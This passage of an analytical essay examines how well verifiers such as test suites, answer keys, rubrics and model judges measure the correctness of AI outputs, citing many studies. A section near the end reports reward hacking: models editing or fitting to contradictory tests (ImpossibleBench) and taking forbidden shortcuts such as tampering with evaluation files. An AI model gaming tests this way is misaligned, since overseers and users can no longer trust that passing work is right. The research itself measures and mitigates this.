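|---|---|---|
| **Output can run** | A sorting function with expected lists; a database query with known results | A program that composes melodies; the code for a web page that should look inviting |
| **Output cannot run** | A word problem with an answer key; a completed Sudoku; the case citations in a legal brief | A letter of condolence; a forecast of whether artificial general intelligence will arrive by 2027 |

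Stoica and colleagues mention a lawyer who submitted a legal brief containing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They propose checking every citation against a database of cases. A brief can't be run like code, but the database can show whether each case exists. It can't show whether the case supports the lawyer's argument, so only part of the brief has such a clear standard of correctness.

The Sudoku is easier to verify than the melody program, even though only the program can be run, so running can't be the decisive property. Running the program can produce a thousand tunes, but it gives little indication of which are good. AlphaCode did gain slightly from running programs without knowing the right outputs, but that worked because correct programs tend to produce the same outputs, and there is no reason to expect good melodies to match.

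The difference between the columns is a matter of degree, even among tasks for GUI agents, which all belong in the top row. "Turn on aeroplane mode" has a clear standard of correctness, while "tidy up my home screen" leaves much more to taste.

### Why many standards need a run

A defender of executability can reply that a standard is often useless until something runs. Even if we know that the sorted list should be 1, 2, 3, we can't tell whether a function returns it until a computer runs the function or a person traces it by hand. Barr and colleagues' definition of a practical test reflects this by requiring at least one input followed by at least one observation. Running a program also provides a weak standard with no extra work, because hardly any program is supposed to crash.

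In *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification*, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) come close to varying only whether the code is run, while keeping the standard of correctness fixed. In all three methods they compare, a language model judges a program against the same written description, without tests or known answers. In the simplest, the model reads the code and gives a verdict. In HoarePrompt, the model also reads the code, but works out the program's state at each step. TRAILS runs the code on several inputs, and the model judges each input-output pair without seeing the code. TRAILS accepts the program if the model approves enough of the pairs.

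One of their examples is a program that predicts the winner of a coin game between Alice and Bob. For one input, it named Bob, although the description implied that Alice should win. When the model simply read the program, it followed the program's logic and approved it. When the model saw only the description, the input and the answer "Bob", it found the contradiction.

Tambon and Papadakis tested three models on two collections of contest programs. They scored the verdicts on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. When TRAILS required approval of 80 percent of the pairs, it beat both other methods in all six comparisons. It beat simple reading by 0.045 to 0.142, with the largest gain from 0.464 to 0.606. They chose the 80 percent cut-off because it worked best. TRAILS also combines several verdicts, while simple reading gives only one, so some of the gain may come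 from averaging. TRAILS used 12 to 22 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as simple reading.

TRAILS can also discard evidence of a bug that a run has exposed. It drops inputs that cause crashes, because it has no reliable standard for which inputs a program should accept and so can't determine whether the code or the input is at fault. One program crashed whenever its first number was larger than its second. TRAILS judged it only on the inputs that worked, and approved it despite the bug.

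Execution can also improve the standard. After finding so many wrong expected outputs, Huang and colleagues built a system in which four model-based agents with different roles debate the expected outputs. A model then writes a candidate version of the function, and the system runs the tests on it. When a test fails, the model receives the error and revises the expected output. On HumanEval, this raised the share of a small open model's expected outputs that were correct from 27.7 to 62.6 percent. CANDOR, an earlier system in which agents discussed the outputs without running any code, reached 26.6 percent. The two systems also organise their discussions differently, so execution may not account for the whole gap.

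The candidate function also comes from a model and may be wrong. If a correct test fails on a faulty candidate, the repair loop pushes the expected output towards the candidate's mistake. The failure shows that the function's output differs from the expected output, but determining which is wrong requires the task description.

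## The case that open-ended tasks can be given verifiers

A request for a condolence letter also describes the task, but the description doesn't settle which of two letters is better. Many everyday uses of chatbots are like this. In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) cite OpenAI usage figures in which writing makes up about a quarter of all ChatGPT messages and about 40 percent of work-related ones.

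A developer training a model to write letters can't use a sample letter as an answer key, because good letters differ too much from one another. The developer needs either criteria for a good letter or a judge who can recognise one, and both cause problems.

Experts often disagree about what is good. For *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had experienced AI safety researchers score research proposals. Before discussing them, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance.

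Judges also respond to features that are easy to see but only loosely connected with quality. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model trained with a learned reward model gave longer and longer responses. Polish can also mislead a judge. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), expert reviewers compared AI models' research proposals with published papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success, so a judge who relied on presentation would miss most of the difference.

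Optimists reply that many parts of quality can be checked separately, so nobody has to check it as a whole. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrics as Rewards* that the usual check in mathematics, whether the final answer matches the key, is a rubric with one item. A developer can add more items. On this view, advice differs from mathematics mainly in how much work someone has to do before the checking starts, as verifier's law would also suggest. Researchers have tried several ways of doing that work, and each substitutes something checkable for quality.

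### A rubric for every question

Gunjal and colleagues start with a question and a reference answer. A strong language model reads both and writes a rubric, usually of seven or eight items, and labels each item essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The pitfalls are mistakes to avoid, and an answer earns credit by avoiding them. During training, the model samples 16 answers to each question, and a model judge decides which items each answer meets. The score is the weight of the items met divided by the total weight:

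score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here k is the number of items, w is an item's weight, and c is 1 if the answer meets the item and 0 if it doesn't. Essential items weigh 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. In a second variant, which did better overall, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single mark from 1 to 10.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. The second variant scored up to 31 percent higher than training on a judge's mark without a rubric. A follow-up experiment on 1,000 of the conversations separates the contributions of the rubric and the reference answer:

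| What guided the judge's mark during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the question | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Rubrics that a model wrote unaided were about as useful as a reference answer alone. They scored 0.3 points higher on 1,000 conversations, which is too small a difference to mean much, although Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubrics significantly surpassed the reference answer. Combining the two added about four points, and the model's rubrics then matched the human ones. Using a model to write rubrics could therefore save money, as long as someone supplies reliable reference answers. A fixed list of general criteria, such as whether the response is concise,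 did worse than rubrics written for individual questions.

The HealthBench results also have a weakness, because in the main experiment the same model, GPT-4o-mini, applied the rubrics in training and graded the final test. The trained model could therefore gain by appealing to that judge's quirks. A second test, on the difficult multiple-choice science questions in GPQA-Diamond, avoids most of this problem. There, training with rubrics beat training on marks the judge gave without them by up to 7 percent, a smaller gain than on HealthBench.

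Rubrics also made weak judges more useful. Gunjal and colleagues asked judge models of different sizes to choose between a practitioner-approved answer and an altered version of it. Every judge picked the approved answer more often when given a rubric, and the smallest judges improved most.

### A dangerous answer with a perfect score

This method scores the features that the rubric's author thought to list, as a substitute for quality. An invented example shows what can go wrong. A user writes: "I'm 58 and take warfarin, a blood thinner. I hit my head yesterday and have had a headache since. Can I take ibuprofen?" The rubric has five items with the weights above.

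| Item | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential: advises against ibuprofen because it makes bleeding more likely | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Essential: recommends that a doctor examine the head injury | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Important: suggests paracetamol instead | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Optional: explains how warfarin works | 0.3 | Met | Not met |
| Pitfall: avoids telling the user to stop taking warfarin | 0.9 | Met | Met |
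| **Score** | | **1.00** | **0.74** |

Answer A explains how warfarin works, warns against ibuprofen, suggests paracetamol, and recommends having a doctor look at the injury at next month's check-up. Answer B tells the user to go to an emergency department now because warfarin makes bleeding inside the skull more likely. It also warns against ibuprofen, which adds to the risk.

B is much better. A headache after a blow to the head can be a sign of such bleeding, and a month's delay could be fatal. But A meets all five items, while B scores 2.9 out of 3.9. If the group contained only these two answers, GRPO would make A more likely and B less likely.

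Adding "today" to the second item would fix this rubric, but its author has to foresee the mistake. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfalls from their model-written rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2 percent. They suspect that models are bad at anticipating which errors a model will make, and suggest that writing useful pitfalls takes human intuition and expertise.

A judge that gives a single mark might catch the problem, because it assesses the whole answer and may have learned that head injuries are urgent for people on warfarin. That could be one reason the single-mark variant did better. But the user's safety would then depend on the judge's own medical knowledge, and a judge with enough of it would need the rubric less.

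### Comparing answers in words with a reference

Many questions have one right answer that people can word differently. Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* that rule-based checks cover surprisingly little even in structured subjects. In the paper's 2025 preprint, Su and colleagues found that rules could handle the reference answers for 60 percent of their school mathematics problems and 45 percent of their college exam questions.

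Their alternative is a model judge that receives the question, the last step of the model's answer and an expert's reference answer. The judge outputs yes or no for whether the answer matches the reference, and the reward is the probability it assigned to yes. Suppose the reference for an economics question is "borrowing costs more" and the model writes "loans become more expensive". A program that searches for the reference text will reject this answer, but a judge that assigns a 90 percent probability to yes will give a reward of 0.9.

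Su and colleagues trained a judge with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 160,000 verdicts from a model ten times larger, and used it to train Qwen2.5-7B. On the college questions, accuracy rose from 15.0 percent before training to 24.2 percent with rule-based rewards, 27.3 percent with yes-or-no verdicts from the judge and 31.2 percent with graded verdicts. The advantage of graded verdicts is unreliable, because under another training algorithm the two kinds gave 29.0 and 29.1 percent.

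The judge's advantage over rules held up better and grew with more training data. With 20,000 questions, the model trained on rule-based rewards scored 26.2 percent and the one trained with the judge scored 30.8 percent. With 100,000, the rule-trained model had fallen to 16.9 percent and the judge-trained model had risen to 35.0 percent. A rule that rejects correct answers for their wording seems to do more damage the longer training goes on.

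The judge relies heavily on the reference answer. The larger model that supplied the verdicts, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, answered only 22.6 percent of the college questions correctly by itself. When it had the reference answers, its verdicts agreed almost perfectly with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the preprint, the larger model also marked the final tests, so any mistake it had passed on to the small judge could inflate the results.

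This method measures quality by agreement with an expert's answer. That suits exams, and all the questions in these experiments had objective answers. Su and colleagues made the college set by deleting the wrong options from multiple-choice questions. Their judge can recognise the same answer in many wordings, but many different condolence letters could be good, and most of them would not match the reference.

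### Turning writing into a choice between two texts

Zhang and colleagues took the opposite approach and turned open-ended prompts into multiple-choice questions. Their method, VMR-RLVR, uses existing collections of prompts with two responses each, one of which was preferred in an earlier evaluation. The model receives both responses in random order, reasons about which is better, and answers A or B. A program checks the answer against the recorded preference.

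This check is as mechanical as any in mathematics, but it tests only whether the model can pick the preferred text. The hope is that a model that learns to recognise good writing will also write better. Training on this check alone made the model's responses very short, so Zhang and colleagues added a small number of ordinary writing prompts, which a learned reward model scored. The method therefore reduces the need for a reward model but doesn't remove it.

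They compared this with conventional training, in which the reward model scored every response, using the same number of examples and computing power. On seven benchmarks of chat, creative writing and instruction following, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 40.8 with the new method and 37.5 with conventional training. Nearly half of the gain came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval, but the model improved on all seven. Training on the same preferences with a standard method that makes the preferred text more probable gave 33.8, so the preferences alone don't explain the result.

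The improvement was much smaller, half a point, on a model without built-in reasoning. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method needs a model that can already reason well. If so, training a model to choose improves its writing only when the model can apply that judgement while composing.

The recorded preferences are also a weaker standard than an answer key. The program marks one letter as correct even when the two responses are equally good, or when the evaluator preferred the longer one for its length. Guessing also succeeds half the time, whatever the reasoning.

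### Looking for the right words in the right order

Jiang and colleagues score the model's own writing, but check only parts of it. Their method, RLVRR, starts with good reference responses to a prompt. A language model lists the key points that a response should cover, then picks out short keywords for each point from the references. The keywords make up about 15 percent of the text. The language model also writes small programs to check features of style, such as length and formatting. No model has to judge the responses during training, and the checks add less than 1 percent to the running time.

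For each key point, a program lists the keywords in the order they appear, including repeats, and finds the longest sequence that the response and the reference have in common:

score for a key point = length of the longest common sequence / length of the longer keyword list

Suppose the reference is a letter to a widow that mentions her husband Tom, his garden and their Sunday lunches, in that order. A new letter that mentions the garden, then Tom, then the lunches has two keywords in the same order as the reference, so it scores 2/3. A letter that covers all three in order but repeats "Tom" eleven more times has 14 keywords, so it scores 3/14. A good letter about his kindness to his students scores zero on this point. Jiang and colleagues use three references and count the best match for each key point, which helps allow for variety, but a good letter can still differ from all three.

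They claim the keywords implicitly capture tone. That seems doubtful for this letter, since a cold or tactless version could still mention Tom, the garden and the lunches in the right order.

### Rewarding the probability of a reference answer

Another family of methods has no separate verifier. In VeriFree and RLPR, which both Zhang and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues discuss, the model reasons about a question, and the training program then measures the probability the model assigns to the reference answer. Reasoning that makes this answer more probable earns a higher reward. If the reference answer is "inflation", reasoning that raises the probability of that word to 0.6 earns a higher reward than reasoning that leaves it at 0.1.

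This suits short answers. Jiang and colleagues note that the original experiments used answers of about ten words. If each word has a probability of 0.8, a ten-word answer has a probability of about 0.11, and a 300-word letter about 10⁻²⁹. Averaging over the words avoids such tiny numbers but leaves a more basic problem. The model may have planned an excellent letter that is nothing like the reference, and this plan would make the reference less probable.

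Zhang and colleagues therefore consider these methods unsuitable for creative writing and subjective questions. The experiments by Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is too strong. They trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 10,000 open-ended prompts with different rewards, and also trained some to imitate reference responses directly. The scores are averages over five benchmarks:

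| Training | 3-billion model | 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Random rewards | 11.0 | 12.6 |
| Overlap in wording with the reference | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| Probability of the reference (RLPR) | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Rubric applied by a model judge | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| Learned reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| Ordered keywords and style checks (RLVRR) | 31.1 | 39.8 |
| Imitating 10,000 references | 26.7 | 36.3 |
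| Imitating 100,000 references | 30.5 | 38.5 |

All the serious rewards, including the probability of the reference, helped a great deal, and the differences between them were comparatively small. RLVRR scored highest, but its developers ran the comparison. Two benchmarks that test whether a response obeys specific instructions accounted for about three quarters of its lead over the reward model at the smaller size, and more at the larger. We would expect checks on length and format to give an advantage there. On the other three benchmarks, where model judges assess the response more broadly, the two rewards were close.

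In the last row, imitating 100,000 good examples without a verifier came within 0.6 points of RLVRR on the smaller model and 1.3 points on the larger. The keyword method needed only a tenth of the data, which is valuable, but it hasn't raised the quality of writing beyond what imitation can reach.

### How models exploit these substitutes

Training a model on a substitute measure of quality can raise its score on that measure without improving the quality itself. Jiang and colleagues tested this by simplifying their own check to reward the share of keywords that appeared anywhere in a response, ignoring order and repetition. The smaller model learned to write extremely long responses that included as many keywords as possible, and its average score fell from 31.1 to 17.8. That was slightly below the 18.1 it scored with only the style checks and no keyword reward.

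Checking keywords in order removes the benefit of stuffing a response with them, as the letter with a dozen Toms shows. With this check, responses grew longer at first, then shortened and stabilized in length. With the learned reward model they stayed long, probably because that model rewarded length. But the ordered check prevents only the exploits that the researchers anticipated. The bare list "Tom, garden, Sunday lunches" would earn full marks for content on that key point, and only the style checks would lower its score.

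Similar complaints about commercial models are harder to confirm or explain. In November 2026 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one experienced user's impression, and it doesn't show which part of training was responsible.

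### Whether skill in mathematics carries over to writing

Verifiers for open-ended tasks would matter less if training on mathematics also made models better at advice and prose. Jiang and colleagues tested this with the 3-billion-parameter model, giving it 10,000 training examples in each case:

| Training examples | Average on six mathematics tests | Average on five open-ended benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
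| None | 46.1 | 9.6 |
| Mathematics, with an answer key | 51.9 | 22.6 |
| Open-ended prompts, with RLVRR | 49.8 | 31.1 |
| Half of each | 51.9 | 30.7 |

They conclude that mathematical training generalises poorly to open-ended tasks. Their results could be read more favourably, since training on mathematics alone produced 60 percent of the open-ended gain that direct training did. However, the starting model had never learned to follow instructions, so much of this gain may come from learning to answer the question at all. A model that already does that well would have less to gain, and the experiment doesn't show whether mathematical training would improve its writing.

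Skill also carried over from open-ended tasks to mathematics, where open-ended training alone raised the average by 3.7 points, nearly two thirds of the gain from mathematical training. Training on both together kept almost all of the gain in each. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a similar result, in which combining answer keys for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematical solutions, which a check of the final answer alone would miss. So a developer has little reason to rely on carry-over when training on both kinds of task works better.

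### Judging research proposals

Research judgement is a harder test of the optimistic case, because a proposal's value depends on work that nobody has done yet. In *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues measured how well AI models predict which AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. They had a model write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions about safety research. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

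Even after discussion, researchers in different pairs agreed only about half the time across all the revised judgements. Where a researcher was strongly confident, agreement rose to 68 percent. Baig and colleagues then kept only comparisons in which a confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart, and limited how often each proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs of proposals. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the recorded preference 77 percent of the time.

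So even here researchers can build a standard, but it takes a lot of work and covers only the clearest cases. Going by the schedule, the 92 pairs took about 90 hours of researchers' time. The keywords and style checks for RLVRR, by contrast, cost about $21 in model fees.

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the recorded preference on 60 percent of the pairs. The others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models at practical tasks at the time. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the ranking of the models means little. But the gap between most models' scores and the researchers' is too wide to be due to chance.

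The models had the same rubric as the researchers, so a lack of written criteria can't explain the gap. The models erred partly because they favored proposals that closely answered the original question, despite the rubric's instruction not to focus on this. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question improved the models' accuracy by 17 points. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 reached 69 percent, which suggests a better procedure could close some of the gap. Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

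These biases matter more in training than the accuracy alone suggests. Random mistakes at the same rate would only cut the learning signal to a fifth of its strength, but a judge that favours proposals for echoing the question would teach a model to echo it. Examples of past preferences did not reliably help either. Some models used them to infer which techniques particular researchers liked, which is little evidence of whether a proposal is good.

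*IdeaTaste* uses later publications as its standard instead of judges' opinions. It gives models the research literature up to 2025, has them write proposals, and measures how closely these match what the same research communities published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, six models used the communities' tasks and methods but rarely proposed the concrete approaches that researchers later used.

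This standard would count a brilliant idea as a failure if nobody pursued it. Expert ratings partly answer this objection, because reviewers scored the proposals that no human paper shared lowest of all. But the standard takes a year to become available, which is far too long for a training run. A developer could use papers from past years instead, but only to train a model whose training data doesn't already include them.

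## Whether a passing test or matching answer shows that the output is right

Test suites and answer keys give wrong verdicts too, although they look more reliable than rubrics and model judges. The case for treating programming and mathematics as the fields where checking works depends on how often those verdicts are wrong.

### Wrong programs that pass

HumanEval, the set of 164 short Python problems used to test CodeT, has an average of 9.6 tests per problem. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) shows that so few tests can miss errors. One problem asks for the items that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's program sorted the shared items and then converted them to a Python set, which doesn't preserve order. It passed every HumanEval test for that problem but failed when both lists were 6, 8, 1.

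To find more errors like this, Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 30 tricky inputs for each problem. A program then produced many more by making small changes to these, such as removing an item from a list. They ran each candidate solution and a reference solution on the same inputs and compared the outputs. With an average of 764 tests per problem, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4 to 76.2 percent. They also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions. One was supposed to recognise valid dates but rejected 31 December because of a missing pair of brackets.

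Problems this small no longer challenge coding agents much. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April's (2026) agent solved 19 of 20 tasks from HumanEval and a similar benchmark, both with extended tests. But the tests for larger software have the same weakness. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, the developers who originally fixed each problem wrote the tests to check their own fix, and had no reason to anticipate every wrong fix someone else might try.

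*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to strengthen these tests. The model first wrote tests for code near the human fix that no existing test ran. It then wrote wrong patches that passed all the tests so far, and added tests to catch them. Thirty leading agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of these patches, or 19.8 percent, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent.

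Some of these rejected patches are nearly right. In one problem, the developers of Django, a web framework, changed how it passes a database password to another program. Their fix converts the password to text, but 25 of the agents' patches don't, so those patches fail if someone has entered the password as a number. The original tests didn't cover that case. But Yu and colleagues examined 100 rejected patches by hand and attributed 47 to wrong logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, so most of these errors were not about data types or boundary values.

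On 53 of the 500 problems, the new tests also required details specific to the human fix, and the researchers had to correct those tests by hand. Excluding those problems leaves 1,683 rejections, about 15 percent of all the patches. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) gives a higher figure, 29.6 percent, but it counts every passing patch that behaved differently from the human fix on some generated test. A patch can behave differently without being wrong, so 15 to 20 percent is the better estimate.

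### When few attempts are right

An average over a whole benchmark hides how little a pass can mean on a hard problem. Suppose a test suite accepts every right program and 2 percent of wrong ones, and a model solves a problem once in 200 tries. In 20,000 tries, the model writes 100 right programs and 19,900 wrong ones. The suite accepts all 100 right programs and 398 wrong ones, so only about 20 percent of the accepted programs are right.

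Applying the precision formula to other cases gives these shares of right programs among those accepted:

| Wrong programs that the suite accepts | Model is right 1 time in 200 | 1 time in 20 | 1 time in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 72% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 91% | 99.5% |
| 0.1% | 83% | 98% | 99.9% |

For 95 percent of accepted programs to be right on the hardest problem, the suite could accept no more than about one in every 3,800 wrong programs. As the model improves, passing the same suite becomes stronger evidence that a program is right, but only if the new model's wrong programs are as easy to catch as the old one's. They may be harder to catch, because a model that makes fewer blatant mistakes may make mostly subtle ones.

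### Right programs that fail

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent of the problems.

On 35.5 percent of the problems, the tests accepted only one particular implementation. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name, so a working solution that uses another name crashes before any test checks its behaviour. On another 18.8 percent, the tests covered behaviour that the description didn't specify. One description mentions a single bug in a mathematical function, but the human fix repaired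 three, and the tests check all of them.

These 138 problems are not a random sample, because models will keep failing a problem that has faulty tests. Still, 59.4 percent of them is 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark even if the other 362 are all sound. The research group Epoch AI had estimated only 5 to 10 percent.

Over-specific tests also make passes harder to interpret. A model is unlikely to guess a function name that the task doesn't state, but it may have seen the human fix in its training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's reasoning included a parameter introduced in a later version of Django, and the tests required that parameter. The patch may well be right, but passing the tests is poor evidence that the model could fix an unfamiliar bug.

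OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and retracts the recommendation. Some tests were too strict and others too lenient. Engineers chose insufficient testing as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the tasks, while a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, put the figure at 4.1 percent.

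### Whether maintainers would accept the patch

A patch that behaves correctly must also fit into software that other people maintain. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by AI agents. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026; a PR, or pull request, is a proposed code change) reports that the maintainers, who didn't know who or what had written each patch, would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests.

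That figure already allows for disagreement among maintainers. METR mixed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had once accepted, in with the models' patches, and the reviewers accepted only 68 percent of them. It therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent, so a model that had 34 percent of its patches accepted scores 50. After this adjustment, the test-based scores were still 24 points higher on average than the maintainers' scores.

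Half is much more than the 15 to 20 percent of patches that stronger tests rejected, mainly because the maintainers applied a broader standard. Some patches failed to solve the problem or broke other code, but the maintainers rejected many for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which tests of behaviour don't detect. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after review. METR suggests that better instructions might fix many of the style problems. The newest model in its study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

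METR also had maintainers review a few patches that had failed the tests, and they found a valid one on only 1 of 27 problems. OpenAI's much higher figure comes from problems that a strong model kept failing, so tests seem to reject valid patches mainly on such problems.

### When a model works towards the test

The 2 percent in the numerical example describes programs that pass by accident, but a model that can see the tests may also pass them on purpose with a wrong program. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this by altering the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written description. If the description implies that f(2) is 4, for example, the altered test might require 5. The model was instructed to follow the description, and to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. Any pass therefore meant that the model had ignored the description,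 either by changing the tests or by fitting its program to them.

When one expected value in the tests was altered, GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the tasks based on SWE-bench but only 2.9 percent of those based on LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter programming problems. The gap may be partly due to the extra tools the model had on the SWE-bench tasks. Neither rate measures how often passes are false in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists.

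The rates also depended heavily on the set-up. On LiveCodeBench tasks whose tests contradicted one another, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92 percent to 1 percent. On similar SWE-bench tasks, an option to flag the problem for a human cut GPT-5's rate from 54 percent to 9 percent, but lowered Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero, but models then solved fewer of the ordinary tasks because they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes.

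Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested thirteen models on tasks that have honest solutions, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. A grader that the models couldn't reach recomputed the results, while a separate program searched the models' logs for shortcuts, such as skipping required steps or tampering with the evaluation. The shortcut rates ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A model can take a forbidden shortcut and still get a correct result, so these are not false positive rates.

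DeepSeek-V3, which shares its original training with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had a rate of only 0.6 percent. R1-Zero's later training was all reinforcement learning, while V3's was mainly imitation of examples. This suggests training on verifier rewards encourages shortcuts, but the models' later training also differed in other ways.

Thaman then made the environment harder to exploit, for instance by protecting the evaluation files and checking intermediate steps. The average shortcut rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, and the models completed almost as many tasks as before. Making the tasks harder raised the shortcut rate. The two Claude models that had previously taken no shortcuts rose to 1.8 and 1.2 percent. Increases that small could be chance, but the rate rose for all thirteen models. The hardest problems are therefore more difficult to verify, both because right answers are scarce and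 because models take shortcuts more often.

### Right answers in the wrong form

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular programs that compare mathematical answers with a key. More than 99 percent of the answers the programs accepted were right, which is far better than the test suites above. But the programs accepted only 86 percent of right answers on average, and 78 percent on a difficult set of problems. Such a program can reject a right answer because it is written as a fraction instead of a decimal, or in different units, such as "180 minutes" instead of "3 hours". Mistaken rejections became more common with stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers.

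*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that of about 226,000 answers that another checker had rejected, 38.5 percent were right. The most common cause of these mistakes was ordinary words in the answer or the key. The 38.5 percent is a share of the rejected answers, which can be much higher than the share of right answers that a checker rejects. For example, if 80 of 100 answers are right and a checker rejects 12 of those along with the 20 wrong ones, it has rejected 15 percent of the right answers, but 37.5 percent of its rejections are mistakes.

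When a checker rejects right answers, it can waste the questions that a model most needs to learn from, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group with no accepted answers. Xu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question. Early in training, the checker found no right answer to about 50 percent of the questions, while language models that reviewed the same answers found none for 35 percent. On the other questions in that gap, about 15 percent of the total, the model had found a right answer and got no credit for it.

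### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An answer key also accepts right answers that come from faulty reasoning. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. Crossing out the two threes in 13/39 gives 1/9, but the correct answer is 1/3.

Measurements of how often models' correct answers rest on faulty reasoning vary widely:

- *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) had people check the reasoning behind 117 correct answers to olympiad-level problems. They judged it sound in only 49.6 percent of cases.
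- *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) found faulty reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are probably higher than usual, because its 32 questions were ones that a weaker model had only ever answered correctly through bad reasoning.
- *EngTrace* (2025) detected arithmetic slips in between 0.6 and 14.3 percent of correct answers to engineering problems, depending on the model.

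Much of the variation comes from what researchers count as a fault. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 solutions that had a correct answer and at least one error. In 22 of them, the error did not undermine the argument for the answer. Either the model had corrected the error or abandoned that line of thought, or the error was in a side remark or a calculation that did not affect the conclusion. The other two solutions reached the right answer by luck.

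A user who only needs the number can ignore an error in the reasoning that didn't affect it, but one who wants a proof, or plans to reuse the method with other numbers, also needs the reasoning checked.

### Whether better checkers solve the problem

Defenders of verifiers can reply that people can find and fix these faults, and that training has worked despite them. The second point has good support. Huang, Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with an ordinary answer-matching program, and its average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0 to 55.0. When a small language model also rechecked the answers the program rejected, the average reached 57.3. The imperfect program alone therefore produced 14.0 of the 16.3 points gained.

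Some of that gain may not have depended on the verdicts, because the closely related Qwen2.5-Math can improve even with random rewards. The extra 2.3 points are better evidence that the checker's accuracy matters, because the two runs differed mainly in the checker. Xu and colleagues also added a small model to catch correct answers that had been wrongly rejected, which raised scores by up to 10 percent on questions whose answers are hard to match.

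Test suites can improve too. Yu and colleagues' method cost about $5 for each problem whose tests it strengthened. In Sion and April's main experiment, an AI agent wrote tests for three software services without seeing the tests written by the agents that built the services. Its tests caught more of the 46 planted faults than the builders' own tests did, and only rarely required incorrect behavior. Using a model from a different company brought no further improvement. OpenAI says that AI agents have made flaws in benchmarks much easier to find.

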